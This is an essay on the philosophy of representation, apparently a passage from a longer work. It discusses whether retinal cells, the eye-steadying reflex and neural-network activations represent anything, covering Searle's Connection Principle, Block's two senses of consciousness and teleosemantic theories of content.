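# Ascribing Representation Without Presupposing Consciousness: Early Sensory Processing and Learned Models

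## What representation and consciousness mean in this debate

Neuroscientists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers often explain what a brain or an artificial network does by saying that one of its internal states represents something, usually something outside it. A vision scientist might write that a retinal cell represents the brightness of a small patch of the scene, and a language-model researcher might write that an activation represents the positive sentiment of a sentence. Neither would expect a colleague to ask whether the cell or the model is conscious of anything. What would have to be the case in the eye or the network for these claims to be true?

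Experts disagree about whether what happens at the retina counts as representation. In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga (2016) compares two passages on the subject. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer calls the firing rates of the receptors in both eyes the "first representation of optical information within the visual system". The philosopher Tyler Burge uses the pattern of light intensities on the retina as his example of an image that does not represent. In these passages, Palmer and Burge disagree about what it takes to be a representation, not about any measurement.

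### Vehicle, content and error

In this debate, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its content is what it represents, and its vehicle is the physical state or pattern of activity that does the representing. On a street map, the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is a layout of streets.

People who study neural networks easily blur the distinction between vehicles and contents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a component of a model, such as a single unit, and sometimes for what the component responds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "How many features does this model have?" can therefore be a question about either vehicles or contents.

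A state misrepresents when it represents things as they are not. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) gives the example of someone who believes that a white wall is red, and says it is widely agreed that any theory of representation must allow for such errors. A state with an unusual cause does not necessarily misrepresent. If a surgeon's electrode triggers the brain state that normally accompanies seeing a dog, and a dog happens to be in the room, the state still matches the scene.

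An artificial neural network turns its input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input. Landau and Keren (2026) write in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, in a network that has learned to classify photographs, early layers may work as edge detectors and later ones may become sensitive to parts of objects. Sometimes a single unit corresponds to such a property, but many researchers now look for directions, which are particular combinations of the values of many units.

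Engineers tend to call any such list of numbers a representation of the input. This is harmless in engineering, but it means that calling something a representation tells us very little about it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that on this usage practically anything causally between a network's input and output counts as a representation.

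### Carrying information

What the loose usage does capture is a statistical relation. One variable carries information about another when knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, measurable in bits. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y.

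Yetman explains the idea with smoke and fire, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a firefighter training school logs 100 mornings, and instructors lit a fire on 50 of them. Smoke was visible on 45 of the mornings with a fire and on 5 of the mornings without one, when an old diesel engine was running. Let X be smoke and Y be fire. Smoke appeared on half of all mornings, so its entropy is H(X) = 1 bit. The probability of smoke is 0.9 given a fire and 0.1 given no fire, so the entropy that remains once Y is known is H(X|Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if smoke were independent of fire, and one bit if smoke appeared on exactly the mornings with a fire.

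Scientists can measure how much information one thing carries about another, but carrying information about something is not the same as representing it. Information is symmetrical. Calculating the same quantity as H(Y) − H(Y|X) again gives 0.53 bits, so the fire carries exactly as much information about the smoke as the smoke does about the fire. Representation runs one way, since a map of Toronto represents Toronto but not the other way around.

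Information is also nearly everywhere. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) consider the most permissive concept of representation, on which any state that carries information about a thing represents it. On this concept, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is, and causes and effects represent each other. Yetman's map carries information about the kind of ink available at the factory where it was printed, though nobody would say that it depicts ink supplies. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, Francis Fallon, Tomás Ryan and their co-authors mention recent recordings in which activity across the brain, including early sensory areas, correlates with what the animal is doing and choosing at the time. Some of that activity may contribute nothing to the choice. Because such correlations are so common, a correlation between a cell's activity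 and a stimulus is weak evidence that the cell represents the stimulus.

The most serious gap is that mutual information does not capture error. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. This person reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But each real position still produces its own pattern of stimulation, so the wearer's visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's.

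Baker and colleagues don't conclude that the permissive concept is a mistake. An engineer can use it to ask which layer of a network preserves most of what a task requires without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it can't be the concept Palmer and Burge disagree about, because Palmer would then be right without needing an argument.

### The disjunction problem

A natural repair, that a state represents whatever causes it, gives the relation a direction but still fails. On this view, if dogs cause a certain pattern of brain activity, the pattern represents dogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed the flaw in the 1980s, and his objection, the disjunction problem, has shaped the field since.

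If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. Suppose a horse in bad light triggers the same pattern in a perceiver that dogs do. Horses in bad light are then among the pattern's causes, so its content is *dog or horse in bad light*. The horse fits that description, so what seemed to be mistaking a horse for a dog counts as correct. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent error. But a state that cannot be wrong does not meet the definition of a representation, so this view threatens the claim that the state has any content.

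The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out Fodor's objections to counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This restriction doesn't explain why the content should be *dog* rather than *dog in good light with a clear view*. It also gives no reason to choose the dog over the intermediate causes, since whenever a dog causes the pattern, so do the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina. Many solutions have been proposed, but none is generally accepted. The most popular ones appeal to biological function and hold that a state represents what it is supposed to respond to, whatever else may trigger it.

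Much the same problem arises for networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network whose task involves telling whether two shapes are the same. The network's workings match the intended computation almost perfectly, but for one pair of different shapes, the relevant internal state is the one that goes with "same", and the output is wrong. One can read this state as misrepresenting the two shapes as the same, which would help explain the wrong output, or as correctly representing *same shape, or this particular pair*. The task counts against the second reading, because the correct value for this pair is "different", but a record of which inputs produce which activations does not include the task. This is one reason why researchers who train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations, usually need further evidence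 before they can say what the activations represent.

Working scientists do not seem to have a settled view of representation that philosophers could adopt. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) report a survey completed by 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. A very large majority agreed that cognition involves representations. The respondents also read about a brain area or a single neuron that responds to faces and rated several descriptions of it. The neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that it "responds to" or "processes" faces, or carries information about them. On whether it "represents" faces, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree", and most answers fell near that midpoint rather than dividing between agreement and disagreement. When the area responded once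 to a house, they were on the whole unwilling to say that it had misrepresented anything. Respondents to an emailed survey are self-selected, and short vignettes may invite caution. Still, the results make it hard to defend a claim about representation by pointing out that scientists talk that way.

### Two senses of "conscious"

The word "conscious" also has different senses that need separating, and most people start with the two that Block (1995) distinguishes in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing and having a pain. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight because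 he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

Experiencing something and having its content available for thought usually go together, but Block describes cases in which only one is present. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along, but its content became available for thought only at noon. For the opposite case, he starts from people with damage to the primary visual cortex, who may say that they see nothing in part of the visual field and yet guess reliably about what is there. Block imagines such a patient who has learned to guess without prompting, so that the knowledge that there is an X on the left simply pops into mind, with no visual experience of the X. As far as he knows, no such patient exists.

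Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that these are two necessary conditions for a single kind of consciousness, rather than two separate kinds. On their account, the sound of a drill that nobody has yet noticed in any way would be processed unconsciously, and an AI system could have access to its own internal states without being conscious at all.

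The two accounts can both accept the point that matters more for representation, which is that access presupposes content. Block defines access in terms of content, so that a state is access conscious because of what a representation of its content is available to do. Asking whether a content is accessible therefore assumes that there is a content. So it is at least coherent to ask whether a state represents before asking whether it is conscious, though representation might still turn out to depend on consciousness for some other reason.

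### Three questions that run together

When people argue over whether an early visual state "really" represents, they may be arguing about whether it has content that can be correct or incorrect, whether it belongs to the whole individual or only to a subsystem, or whether it is conscious. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others.

According to a standard account in cognitive science, when someone hears a sentence, their language system builds a parse tree, a structure that groups the words into phrases. Yetman counts parse trees among the paradigm cases of representation and adds that representations need not be conscious. Someone who hears a remark about the weather may never have heard of a noun phrase, so the parse tree represents something without being conscious. It is also subpersonal, meaning that it belongs to a subsystem rather than to the whole person.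 Block mentions that some philosophers have supposed that parts of a brain, perhaps each hemisphere, might have phenomenally conscious states of their own. If so, a state could be both subpersonal and conscious.

Many bad arguments confuse these questions. "The retina's activity is not conscious, so the person does not perceive it, so it represents nothing" contains two inferences, and each needs its own defence. People also make the reverse mistake when they find that a model has an internal state representing sadness and conclude that the model is sad. The question of ownership is especially hard to settle for language models because it is not obvious what the individual would be.

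Most of the disagreement in the literature concerns detectors. In Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, a detector is a mechanism that is set off by a specific stimulus and triggers a specific effect. On the liberal view, many simple detectors and early stages of processing are representations. *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), which opposes this view, says it extends to some internal states of plants and bacteria. On the demanding view, representation requires more than detection with a function, for instance the capacity to represent a property as the same while sensory stimulation changes, some independence from any single behaviour, or consciousness.

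Artiga observes that both camps accept that a representation must have conditions under which it is accurate, and that calling something a representation must help to explain something. They disagree about whether simple detectors meet the second requirement. Burge holds that once a biologist has described what a simple sensory state is sensitive to and what that sensitivity is for, calling the state "accurate" explains nothing further. Artiga replies that it does explain something further. Both can make their case without mentioning consciousness, but the philosopher John Searle would object, because he holds that a state can represent only if it is at least in principle accessible to consciousness.

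## The eye-steadying reflex and Searle's claim that representation requires access to consciousness

Someone who shakes their head while reading a printed page can usually keep reading, because the vestibulo-ocular reflex turns their eyes the opposite way. If the head turns right at 100 degrees a second, the eyes turn left at about the same speed, and the image of the page hardly moves on the retina. If the eyes stayed fixed in their sockets, the image would sweep across the retina at roughly that speed and blur.

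Searle describes the mechanism in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). When the head turns, fluid moves in the semicircular canals of the inner ear and makes neurons fire. Their signals enter the brain along the eighth cranial nerve and take two parallel pathways through the brain stem and cerebellum to the motor neurons that drive the eye muscles. One of these pathways can learn. With spectacles that doubled the size of everything, the same head turn would require an eye movement of about 200 degrees a second, and the reflex adjusts toward this faster movement when someone wears magnifying lenses.

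Searle denies that the brain follows an unconscious rule here to turn the eyes as fast as the head in the opposite direction. He grants that the rule predicts the eye movements well, including responses to head movements the person has never made before, and that the learning looks like a revision of the rule. But he would replace this account with two plainer statements, neither of which mentions a rule represented in the head. The first is that when someone looks at an object while their head is moving, the mechanism moves their eyes. The second is that this movement keeps the image stable, which improves their vision.

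Searle takes as his model the way Darwin changed the study of plants. People used to say that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun because it wants to survive. Biologists now say that a hormone, auxin, makes the leaves turn, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. They treat survival as an effect of the turning rather than the goal that explains it. Searle calls this switch an inversion of the explanation and wants cognitive science to make the same change. The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman thought it already had. In a commentary on Searle's work, he wrote that neuroscientists use purposeful language as shorthand, and that informed students know how to unpack it into mechanism and function.

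But nothing so far shows that the reflex doesn't involve following a rule. A driver who keeps to the left in Britain also thinks with neurons, and Searle believes that this driver is literally following a rule. So knowing how the reflex works isn't enough to rule out a representation. Searle needs a general reason why the driver can have an unconscious rule and the brain stem can't. He argues for this difference without mentioning the reflex, which he introduces afterwards as an illustration.

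### The Connection Principle

Searle (1990) first brought the argument to a wide audience in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, where he defended his Connection Principle. According to this principle, an unconscious state can have intentionality, meaning that it is really about something, only if it is accessible in principle to consciousness.

Searle's argument depends mostly on a feature he calls aspectual shape. People always think of a thing under some aspects and not others. Someone may want water without wanting H₂O, perhaps because they know no chemistry, even though water is H₂O. In *The Explanation of Cognition*, Searle (1997) applies the idea to rules. Given how British cars are built, "drive on the left" and "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" produce the same driving on a two-lane road. He follows only the first rule, though either would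 predict what he does.

The argument has six steps:

1. Some states are really about something, while other things only behave as if they were. Water flowing downhill seems to look for the easiest route, but it isn't looking for anything. Only the real kind of aboutness is mental.
2. States that are really about something always have an aspectual shape, whether or not they are conscious.
3. Facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, never amount to an aspectual shape. Someone who reaches for water reaches for H₂O with the same movement, and a complete list of firing neurons is not yet a description of wanting one and not the other.
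4. While a state is unconscious, it consists of nothing but neurophysiology. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, but only neurons are at work in his head.
5. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspectual shape only by being a possible conscious thought or experience.
6. So when we ascribe an unconscious belief or desire to someone, we are ascribing to their brain the capacity to cause conscious thoughts with that shape.

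Repression or brain damage may block this capacity without destroying it. Searle calls states that are accessible in principle "shallow unconscious" and those that are not "deep unconscious", and he concludes that no deep unconscious state is about anything. A person's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris remains accessible in principle while they are thinking of something else. The fatty coating around nerve fibres is not accessible in this way, even if thinking depends heavily on it.

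The rule for steadying the eyes also fails Searle's requirement, if he is right that nobody could ever become conscious of following it. So does much of what vision scientists postulate between the retina and experience. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie one above the other between converging lines, and the upper one looks longer. A standard explanation is that the visual system takes the convergence as a sign of distance and infers that the upper line, being farther away, must be longer. Searle would accept that we experience the upper line as longer and more distant, but he would explain that experience by a mechanism that involves no inference.

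Cognitive scientists could agree with Searle not to call such states "mental" and carry on as before. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, a commentary on Searle's 1990 article, Block doubts that many of them care whether the states are mental. They care that the states represent, and Block notes that Searle's argument applies equally to representation.

### Accessible to whom?

Block mainly objects to the words "in principle". Searle had imagined people who seek water but can never become conscious of wanting it, although their brains contain the configuration that, in everyone else, goes with wanting water. Searle counts their desire as accessible in principle because configurations of that kind cause the conscious desire, and something in these people prevents this.

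Block runs the same reasoning in the other direction. In some dialects of English, the "ng" in "finger" is hard and the "ng" in "singer" is soft. Speakers extend the pattern to new words, so if they learn that "to bling" is to look under tables, they call someone who does it a "blinger", with the soft sound. Linguists might explain this with an internal rule that no speaker can become aware of, the sort of rule Searle rejects. Block then imagines a species whose members have the same brain state as these speakers but are conscious of applying the rule. By Searle's reasoning, the rule is accessible in principle to ordinary speakers too, and they merely have a blockage.

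The same argument applies to the reflex. We can imagine people whose brain stems do exactly what ours do, but who can feel themselves matching the speed of their eyes to the speed of their head. Searle might answer that Block's more conscious species is imaginary, whereas people with conscious desires for water exist. But then whether a brain state represents anything would depend on who else exists, which is odd for a property that is supposed to be intrinsic to the state.

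Block also asks what Searle means by "conscious". If he means access conscious, the principle looks arbitrary, since two states could be alike in themselves and differ only in which other parts of the brain can use them. If he means phenomenally conscious, he has to show that the states he rejects lack phenomenal consciousness, which Block does not think is obvious. Many cognitive scientists picture the mind as a set of partly independent modules, and a module might have experiences that never reach the systems that control speech.

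In his reply, Searle rejects the first meaning. By consciousness he means the awareness a person has from waking until they fall into dreamless sleep or otherwise lose consciousness, and he counts dreams as conscious too. Block had mentioned drivers who arrive at the office and recall nothing of the trip. Searle says they were conscious of the road all along, at the edge of their attention, or they would have crashed. This is a fair answer about drivers, but it doesn't help with the modules, because we can't infer from a person being awake and attentive whether a circuit in their brain stem has an experience of its own.

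### What exactly has to be accessible?

In *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), Fodor and Lepore look for a version of the principle that is plausible and that cognitive scientists would have to deny. Such a version must say that the very state that occurred unconsciously could have been conscious. Nobody disputes the weaker claim that we can conceive of an unconscious state's being conscious. Cognitive scientists can also accept that some state with the same content can be conscious, since linguists consciously think about the rules of grammar and a physiologist can consciously entertain the rule for steadying the eyes.

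Fodor and Lepore see no reason to believe this. Becoming conscious usually changes what a state does, and a state that did something very different might not have been the same state. Their example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this state guess the word's first letter and number of syllables more often than chance would allow. On one standard account, memory contains an entry for each word, and a person recalls the word when its entry's activation crosses a threshold. When a word is on the tip of the tongue, activation is below that threshold but high enough to influence guesses. Fodor and Lepore admit they don't know whether the very event of having the word on the tip of the tongue could have been an event of consciously remembering it, and they find such questions confusing. But Searle's claim requires that it could have been, in this case and every other case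 of this kind. They also concede that the objection is technical and that someone might find a better formulation.

Searle replied in the same year, and González-Castán (1999) quotes the central passages in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*. Searle compares "accessible in principle" with "poisonous". A substance can be a poison without poisoning anyone, because its structure gives it the power to poison. Similarly, talk of unconscious mental states refers to "the causal powers of the system". On this reading, there is only a brain that can produce certain conscious thoughts, and no individual state has to persist as it passes into consciousness.

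This deals with the puzzle about individual states, but it makes it harder to say why unconscious beliefs count as mental. González-Castán points out that a seed can produce a tree, yet nobody calls a seed an unconscious tree. If an unconscious belief is only a neural structure that can cause a conscious one, he sees no need to call it a mental state. Few cognitive scientists would deny that such structures exist.

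Schröder (1995) raises a related objection in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, arguing that potential consciousness does not preserve aspectual shape as actual consciousness does. Searle's own comparison is with a bottle of poison, which isn't poisoning anybody while it sits on a shelf. By the same reasoning, the sleeper's brain could represent Denver under some aspect but isn't doing so while he sleeps. Yet step 2 requires unconscious states to have an aspectual shape, and that requirement generated the puzzle. Searle can say that they have it only as a capacity. But then the sleeping belief and the reflex are both, at the time, just neurons with certain powers. One can cause a thought and the other an eye movement, which is a real difference, but it isn't obvious that it is the difference between representing and not representing.

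Ludwig (1993) accepts the connection principle, but his paper *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle* may be the most damaging criticism of Searle's argument. It focuses on the move from step 4 to step 5, which works only if the neurophysiology of an unconscious state is not enough to give it an aspectual shape. "Not enough" could mean that a description of the neurons doesn't logically entail an aspectual shape. That may be true, but the neurons could still cause the state to have one, just as Searle thinks they do in conscious states, so step 5 would not follow. Or it could mean that neurons can't cause aspectual shape at all. Then conscious thoughts would lack it too, but Searle insists that neurophysiology is causally sufficient for every mental fact. The only option left is that neurons can cause aspectual shape only in conscious states, which is what the argument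 was supposed to prove.

Searle answered that specifying the neurons does not yet specify the aspectual shape. Ludwig accepts this but replies that the same is true of conscious states, so it gives no reason to treat unconscious states differently. It is hard to see a way around this reply. Step 5 also depends on the assumption that only consciousness could supply the missing shape. Shani (2007) proposes an alternative in *Consciousness and the first person*. He holds that having a point of view depends on a more basic capacity for autonomous conduct, which need not involve consciousness.

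### Content that originates in experience

Philosophers still defend the idea behind the principle, but with other arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), they increasingly see the phenomenal intentionality theory as one of the main approaches to aboutness. On this theory, some states are about things because of what it is like to be in them, and all other aboutness derives at least partly from theirs. In an influential 2002 defence of the view, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that if a brain kept in a vat since birth had the same experiences as an ordinary person, its thoughts and perceptions would be about many of the same things, even though its causal contact with the world was completely different.

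Searle applied a test to each unconscious state. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality begin with experience and disagree about what to say about everything else.

Some deny that most unconscious states have content. Angela Mendelovici holds roughly this view about unconscious processing, though she allows that these states may track features of the world and play useful roles. On this view, a signal in the vestibular nerve would only carry information about how fast the head is turning and help to move the eyes. A physiologist could keep every measurement and treat "represents" as convenient shorthand. The drawback is that, strictly speaking, early vision would contain no errors before an experience occurs.

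Others, such as Horgan and Tienson, favour the view that unconscious states can derive content from conscious experience if they are connected to it in the right way. This suits the belief about the Eiffel Tower, which leads to conscious thoughts about the Eiffel Tower. The view is harder to apply to early sensory states. Activity in the retina might inherit content from the visual experience it helps to produce, but the blood supply to the eye and the coating on the optic nerve also contribute to that experience, and neither represents anything. Anyone who takes this view has to say which connections count. The pathway that drives the reflex seems a poor candidate for inheriting content in any case, since its immediate product is an eye movement.

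Uriah Kriegel offers an account based on interpretation. Roughly, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it, and the interpreter's conscious states supply the original aboutness. This fits scientific practice better. If the best way to make sense of a retinal cell is to treat it as representing brightness, then it represents brightness, whether or not anyone is interpreting it. But the account seems to get the order of explanation backwards. Scientists usually cite what a state represents to explain what the system does, whereas on Kriegel's account the state has its content because of how an interpreter would make sense of the system.

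Block objected to Searle that early sensory states might come with experiences of their own, which the person can't report. If they do, a defender of phenomenal intentionality could ascribe content to those states directly, but nobody has a good way of finding out whether they do.

### The appeal to successful science

Many cognitive scientists never felt the need for any of these options. Fodor and Lepore say Searle's argument didn't impress them because it would rule out theories that have succeeded in linguistics and psychology. Block describes an experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett in which listeners heard different speech in each ear and attended to one side. They could report only superficial features of the speech on the other side, such as whether the voice was male or female. Yet the words on that side influenced which of two meanings they gave to ambiguous sentences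 on the attended side. A natural explanation is that something in the listeners represented the meaning of words they could not report. Searle could still say that they heard those words at the edge of consciousness, so the experiment alone doesn't refute him.

Searle also has a general reply to the appeal to success. Noam Chomsky had argued that if our best theory of how people use language invokes certain rules, that is enough to say the rules help to cause what people do. Searle objects that this assumes such rules are possible. If they aren't, the best theory should treat the patterns in people's speech as products of neural structures that need not resemble any rule. But this reply depends on the Connection Principle. Without an independent reason to think that inaccessible representations are impossible, the success of theories that posit them is evidence for them, as it would be for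 any other unobserved cause.

Once physiologists know the reflex's pathways and how strongly the eyes respond to a given head movement, adding that the brain "follows a rule" explains little, and Searle seems right to drop it. Giving up the rule doesn't require giving up representation, however, because a system can represent something without representing the rule by which it operates. Searle draws a similar distinction himself. Seeing one face may remind someone of another because the two are alike, without the person following any rule about likeness. A naturalist can likewise say that signals from the inner ear represent how fast the head is turning, and that the brain stem simply converts them into eye movements.

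Such signals even seem capable of error. When someone stops after spinning on an office chair, the fluid in the canals keeps moving, and the eyes keep correcting for a turn that has ended. Searle would reply that the fluid simply moved and the eyes followed, and that calling this an "error" expresses our interest in seeing clearly. Similarly, he says that the heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and that pumping counts as its function only because we care about staying alive. Theories that base content on biological function can be right only if he is wrong about this, because according to them natural selection or learning determines what a signal is for, regardless of what anyone cares about.

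## Retinal cells: why responding to a stimulus is not enough

Retinal ganglion cells are the last stage of processing inside the eye. Light-sensitive cells at the back of the retina pass signals through a few other kinds of cell to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Physiologists have recorded from ganglion cells since the 1930s and can predict fairly well when the cells will fire. But knowing what makes a cell respond is not enough to know what it represents.

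### Centre minus surround

Each ganglion cell responds to light from one small region of the scene, its receptive field. In the standard textbook cell, this region has a round centre and a ring around it, the surround. Light in the centre makes an "on-centre" cell fire faster, and light in the surround makes it fire more slowly. "Off-centre" cells do the reverse. Leaving out complications such as the eye's adjustment to the overall level of light, an on-centre cell performs a subtraction:

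R = C − wS

Here C is the average light in the centre, S is the average light in the surround, and w is the weight of the surround. R is the change from the cell's resting rate, so a negative value means the cell fires more slowly than at rest.

Let w be 0.9, and measure light in arbitrary units. If the whole receptive field falls on an evenly lit dark wall that sends 10 units of light to the eye, the response is 10 − 9 = 1. An evenly lit pale wall that sends 50 units produces a response of 50 − 45 = 5, so an increase of 40 units of light raises the response by only 4.

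Now suppose the two walls meet, with one cell on each side of the edge. Each cell has its centre entirely on one wall and a quarter of its surround on the other.

| Position of the cell's centre | Centre (C) | Surround (S) | Response (C − 0.9S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wall, far from the edge | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Dark wall, beside the edge | 10 | 20 | −8 |
| Pale wall, beside the edge | 50 | 40 | 14 |
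| Pale wall, far from the edge | 50 | 50 | 5 |

The cells beside the edge depart furthest from their resting rate, which is why textbooks describe this circuit as emphasising contrast.

However, we can't tell from the formula what the cell represents. If a grey patch sends 30 units of light to the eye and exactly fills the centre, the response is 30 − 45 = −15 against the pale wall and 30 − 9 = 21 against the dark wall. If the cell represents how bright the patch is, at least one of these responses must be wrong, because the patch is the same. Both can be right if the cell represents how the patch compares with its surroundings, but it performs the same subtraction in either case.

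### Pressing on the eye

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023), in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, consider whether retinal ganglion cells also represent touch, a stranger candidate than brightness or contrast. For simplicity, they ignore the receptive field's surround and start from the usual view that a ganglion cell represents a spot of light in a particular direction. They then ask what would happen if neuroscientists tested this view the way they test others.

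Suppose a neuron fires when someone looks at a picture of a face. One neuroscientist thinks it represents faces, another thinks it represents ovals, and a third suspects it responded only to the nose. They can show the person ovals that aren't faces, faces that aren't oval, and noses on their own, and keep the hypothesis that best predicts the neuron's responses.

When applied to the eye, this method favors a hypothesis that neuroscientists consider absurd, that retinal ganglion cells represent touch as well as light. Pressing on the eyeball makes people see patches of light, known as phosphenes, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein take this as a sign that pressure makes ganglion cells fire. If the cells represented only light, and representing were just responding, pressing on the eye in the dark should not affect them. The hypothesis that they represent both light and touch predicts the response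 correctly, and further recordings under pressure would only strengthen the case for it. Similarly, drinking alcohol changes activity in the vestibular system, which supplies the signals for the eye-steadying reflex, but nobody concludes that this system represents how much a person has drunk.

What people experience when they press on their eyes doesn't settle whether retinal cells represent light alone or "light and touch". People see light and don't feel touch with their retinas, but this only shows what the rest of the visual system does with the signal. Someone who favoured "light and touch" could say that later stages handle some of their input badly. Appealing to experience is also no help with an anaesthetised animal or a retina in a dish, which physiologists have used for many of their recordings.

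Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neuronal data can by itself conclusively decide between two hypotheses about what a neuron represents, because anyone defending a hypothesis can classify the responses that don't fit it as misrepresentations. Sometimes, as with pressure on the eye, they think this is the right classification. They still consider a neuron's responses important evidence.

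They illustrate this with an imagined neuron in the visual cortex that responds only to long, rope-like shapes. A neuroscientist who thinks that some visual neurons help animals avoid danger may say that it represents snakes and that it misrepresents a garden hose. A colleague who thinks that visual neurons serve to describe the scene accurately may say that it represents elongated objects and that its response to the hose is correct. Both accept all the recordings of the neuron, so to settle the matter they would have to agree on what the neuron is for.

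Watching behaviour helps, but it may not be enough either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which always moves in the direction of the active receptors. Its behaviour fits the view that the receptors represent "light" as well as the view that they represent "light or touch". Suppose biologists then discover that its ancestors' food tended to be near well-lit areas, and that moving towards a touch brought no comparable benefit. Although the creature's nerves and movements haven't changed, the biologists now know more about why it has them, and could reasonably call the receptors light receptors and treat the response to touch as a side effect.

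### Content from function

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein describe how scientists identify representations but make no claim about what representations are. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that base content on biological function, does make a claim about what they are. Most versions explain functions by history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes an influential definition by the philosopher Karen Neander. Roughly, an organ's proper function is whatever organs of that type did for an organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favour them. The heart's function is therefore pumping rather than thumping, because only the pumping helped ancestors survive, and this is so regardless of what anyone cares about.

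An organ can have a proper function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Teleosemantics uses this difference between what something does and what its function is to explain how a representation can be wrong. Fred Dretske, for example, proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

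Ruth Millikan puts more weight on how an organism uses its signals. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. In one of her standard examples, a beaver (the producer) slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers (the consumers) dive for cover. On past occasions, diving benefited beavers and helped to preserve the habit. The splashes had to correspond to danger at that place and time for diving to bring that benefit, so a splash represents danger there and then. A beaver that slaps the water at a harmless floating log has raised a false alarm. The signal can be wrong often, as long as it was right often enough for the consumers to benefit.

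The same reasoning applies inside an animal. For the retina, the producer is the circuitry of the eye, and the consumers are the later stages of vision and the systems that guide movement. These consumers helped our ancestors because the firing of ganglion cells corresponded to light arriving from particular directions, not because it corresponded to pressure on the eyeball. So when someone presses on an eye in the dark, the cells misrepresent light as being present, although nothing in the eye is broken.

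This explanation doesn't mention consciousness, which is much of its appeal for anyone who wants to say what early sensory states represent without first deciding whether those states are conscious.

### Swampman

Because teleosemantics relies on history, it has trouble with things that have none. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a perfect physical duplicate of him. This Swampman would talk philosophy with Davidson's friends, who would notice nothing unusual. But neither natural selection nor learning has shaped him, so on standard teleosemantic theories his organs have no functions and his brain states represent nothing. If he pressed a thumb against his eye, his ganglion cells would fire exactly as Davidson's would, but on these theories the firing wouldn't be an error, because the cells have no function to fail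 at.

Most people find this hard to believe, partly because of consciousness. Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious depends only on their physical state at the time. If so, Swampman is conscious as soon as he appears. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies open to teleosemanticists. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on present physical state. Neander and David Papineau hold that a being could be conscious even if none of its states were about anything. Teleosemantics can explain what a retinal cell represents without mentioning consciousness, but its defenders still have to take a position on how consciousness and representation are related.

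*What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond 2025) explains why Millikan thinks Swampman is the wrong kind of example. Scientists need categories whose members are alike for a good reason, so that what they learn about some members will hold for others. People and parrots have similar visual systems because they share an evolutionary history. Swampman resembles us only because a philosopher imagined him that way. His states therefore don't belong to the category that cognitive scientists study, so they can't be counterexamples to a theory about that category.

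Richmond accepts this but thinks Swampman has another use. A teacher might show a physics student that quantum mechanics does not depend on conscious observers by describing a universe in which a laboratory pops into existence and nobody is conscious. The standard explanations of the laboratory's experiments would still work, so consciousness contributes nothing to their success. It doesn't matter how fantastic the universe is, because the teacher isn't offering it as a specimen. We can use Swampman in the same way to test whether cognitive scientists' explanations would work equally well without a history of selection.

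For the retina, the answer seems to depend on what we want to explain. An account of how pressure leads to firing, and how firing leads to a seen flash, works as well for Swampman as for Davidson, but an account of why the flash is a mistake may not work as well for Swampman.

### Functions that come from learning

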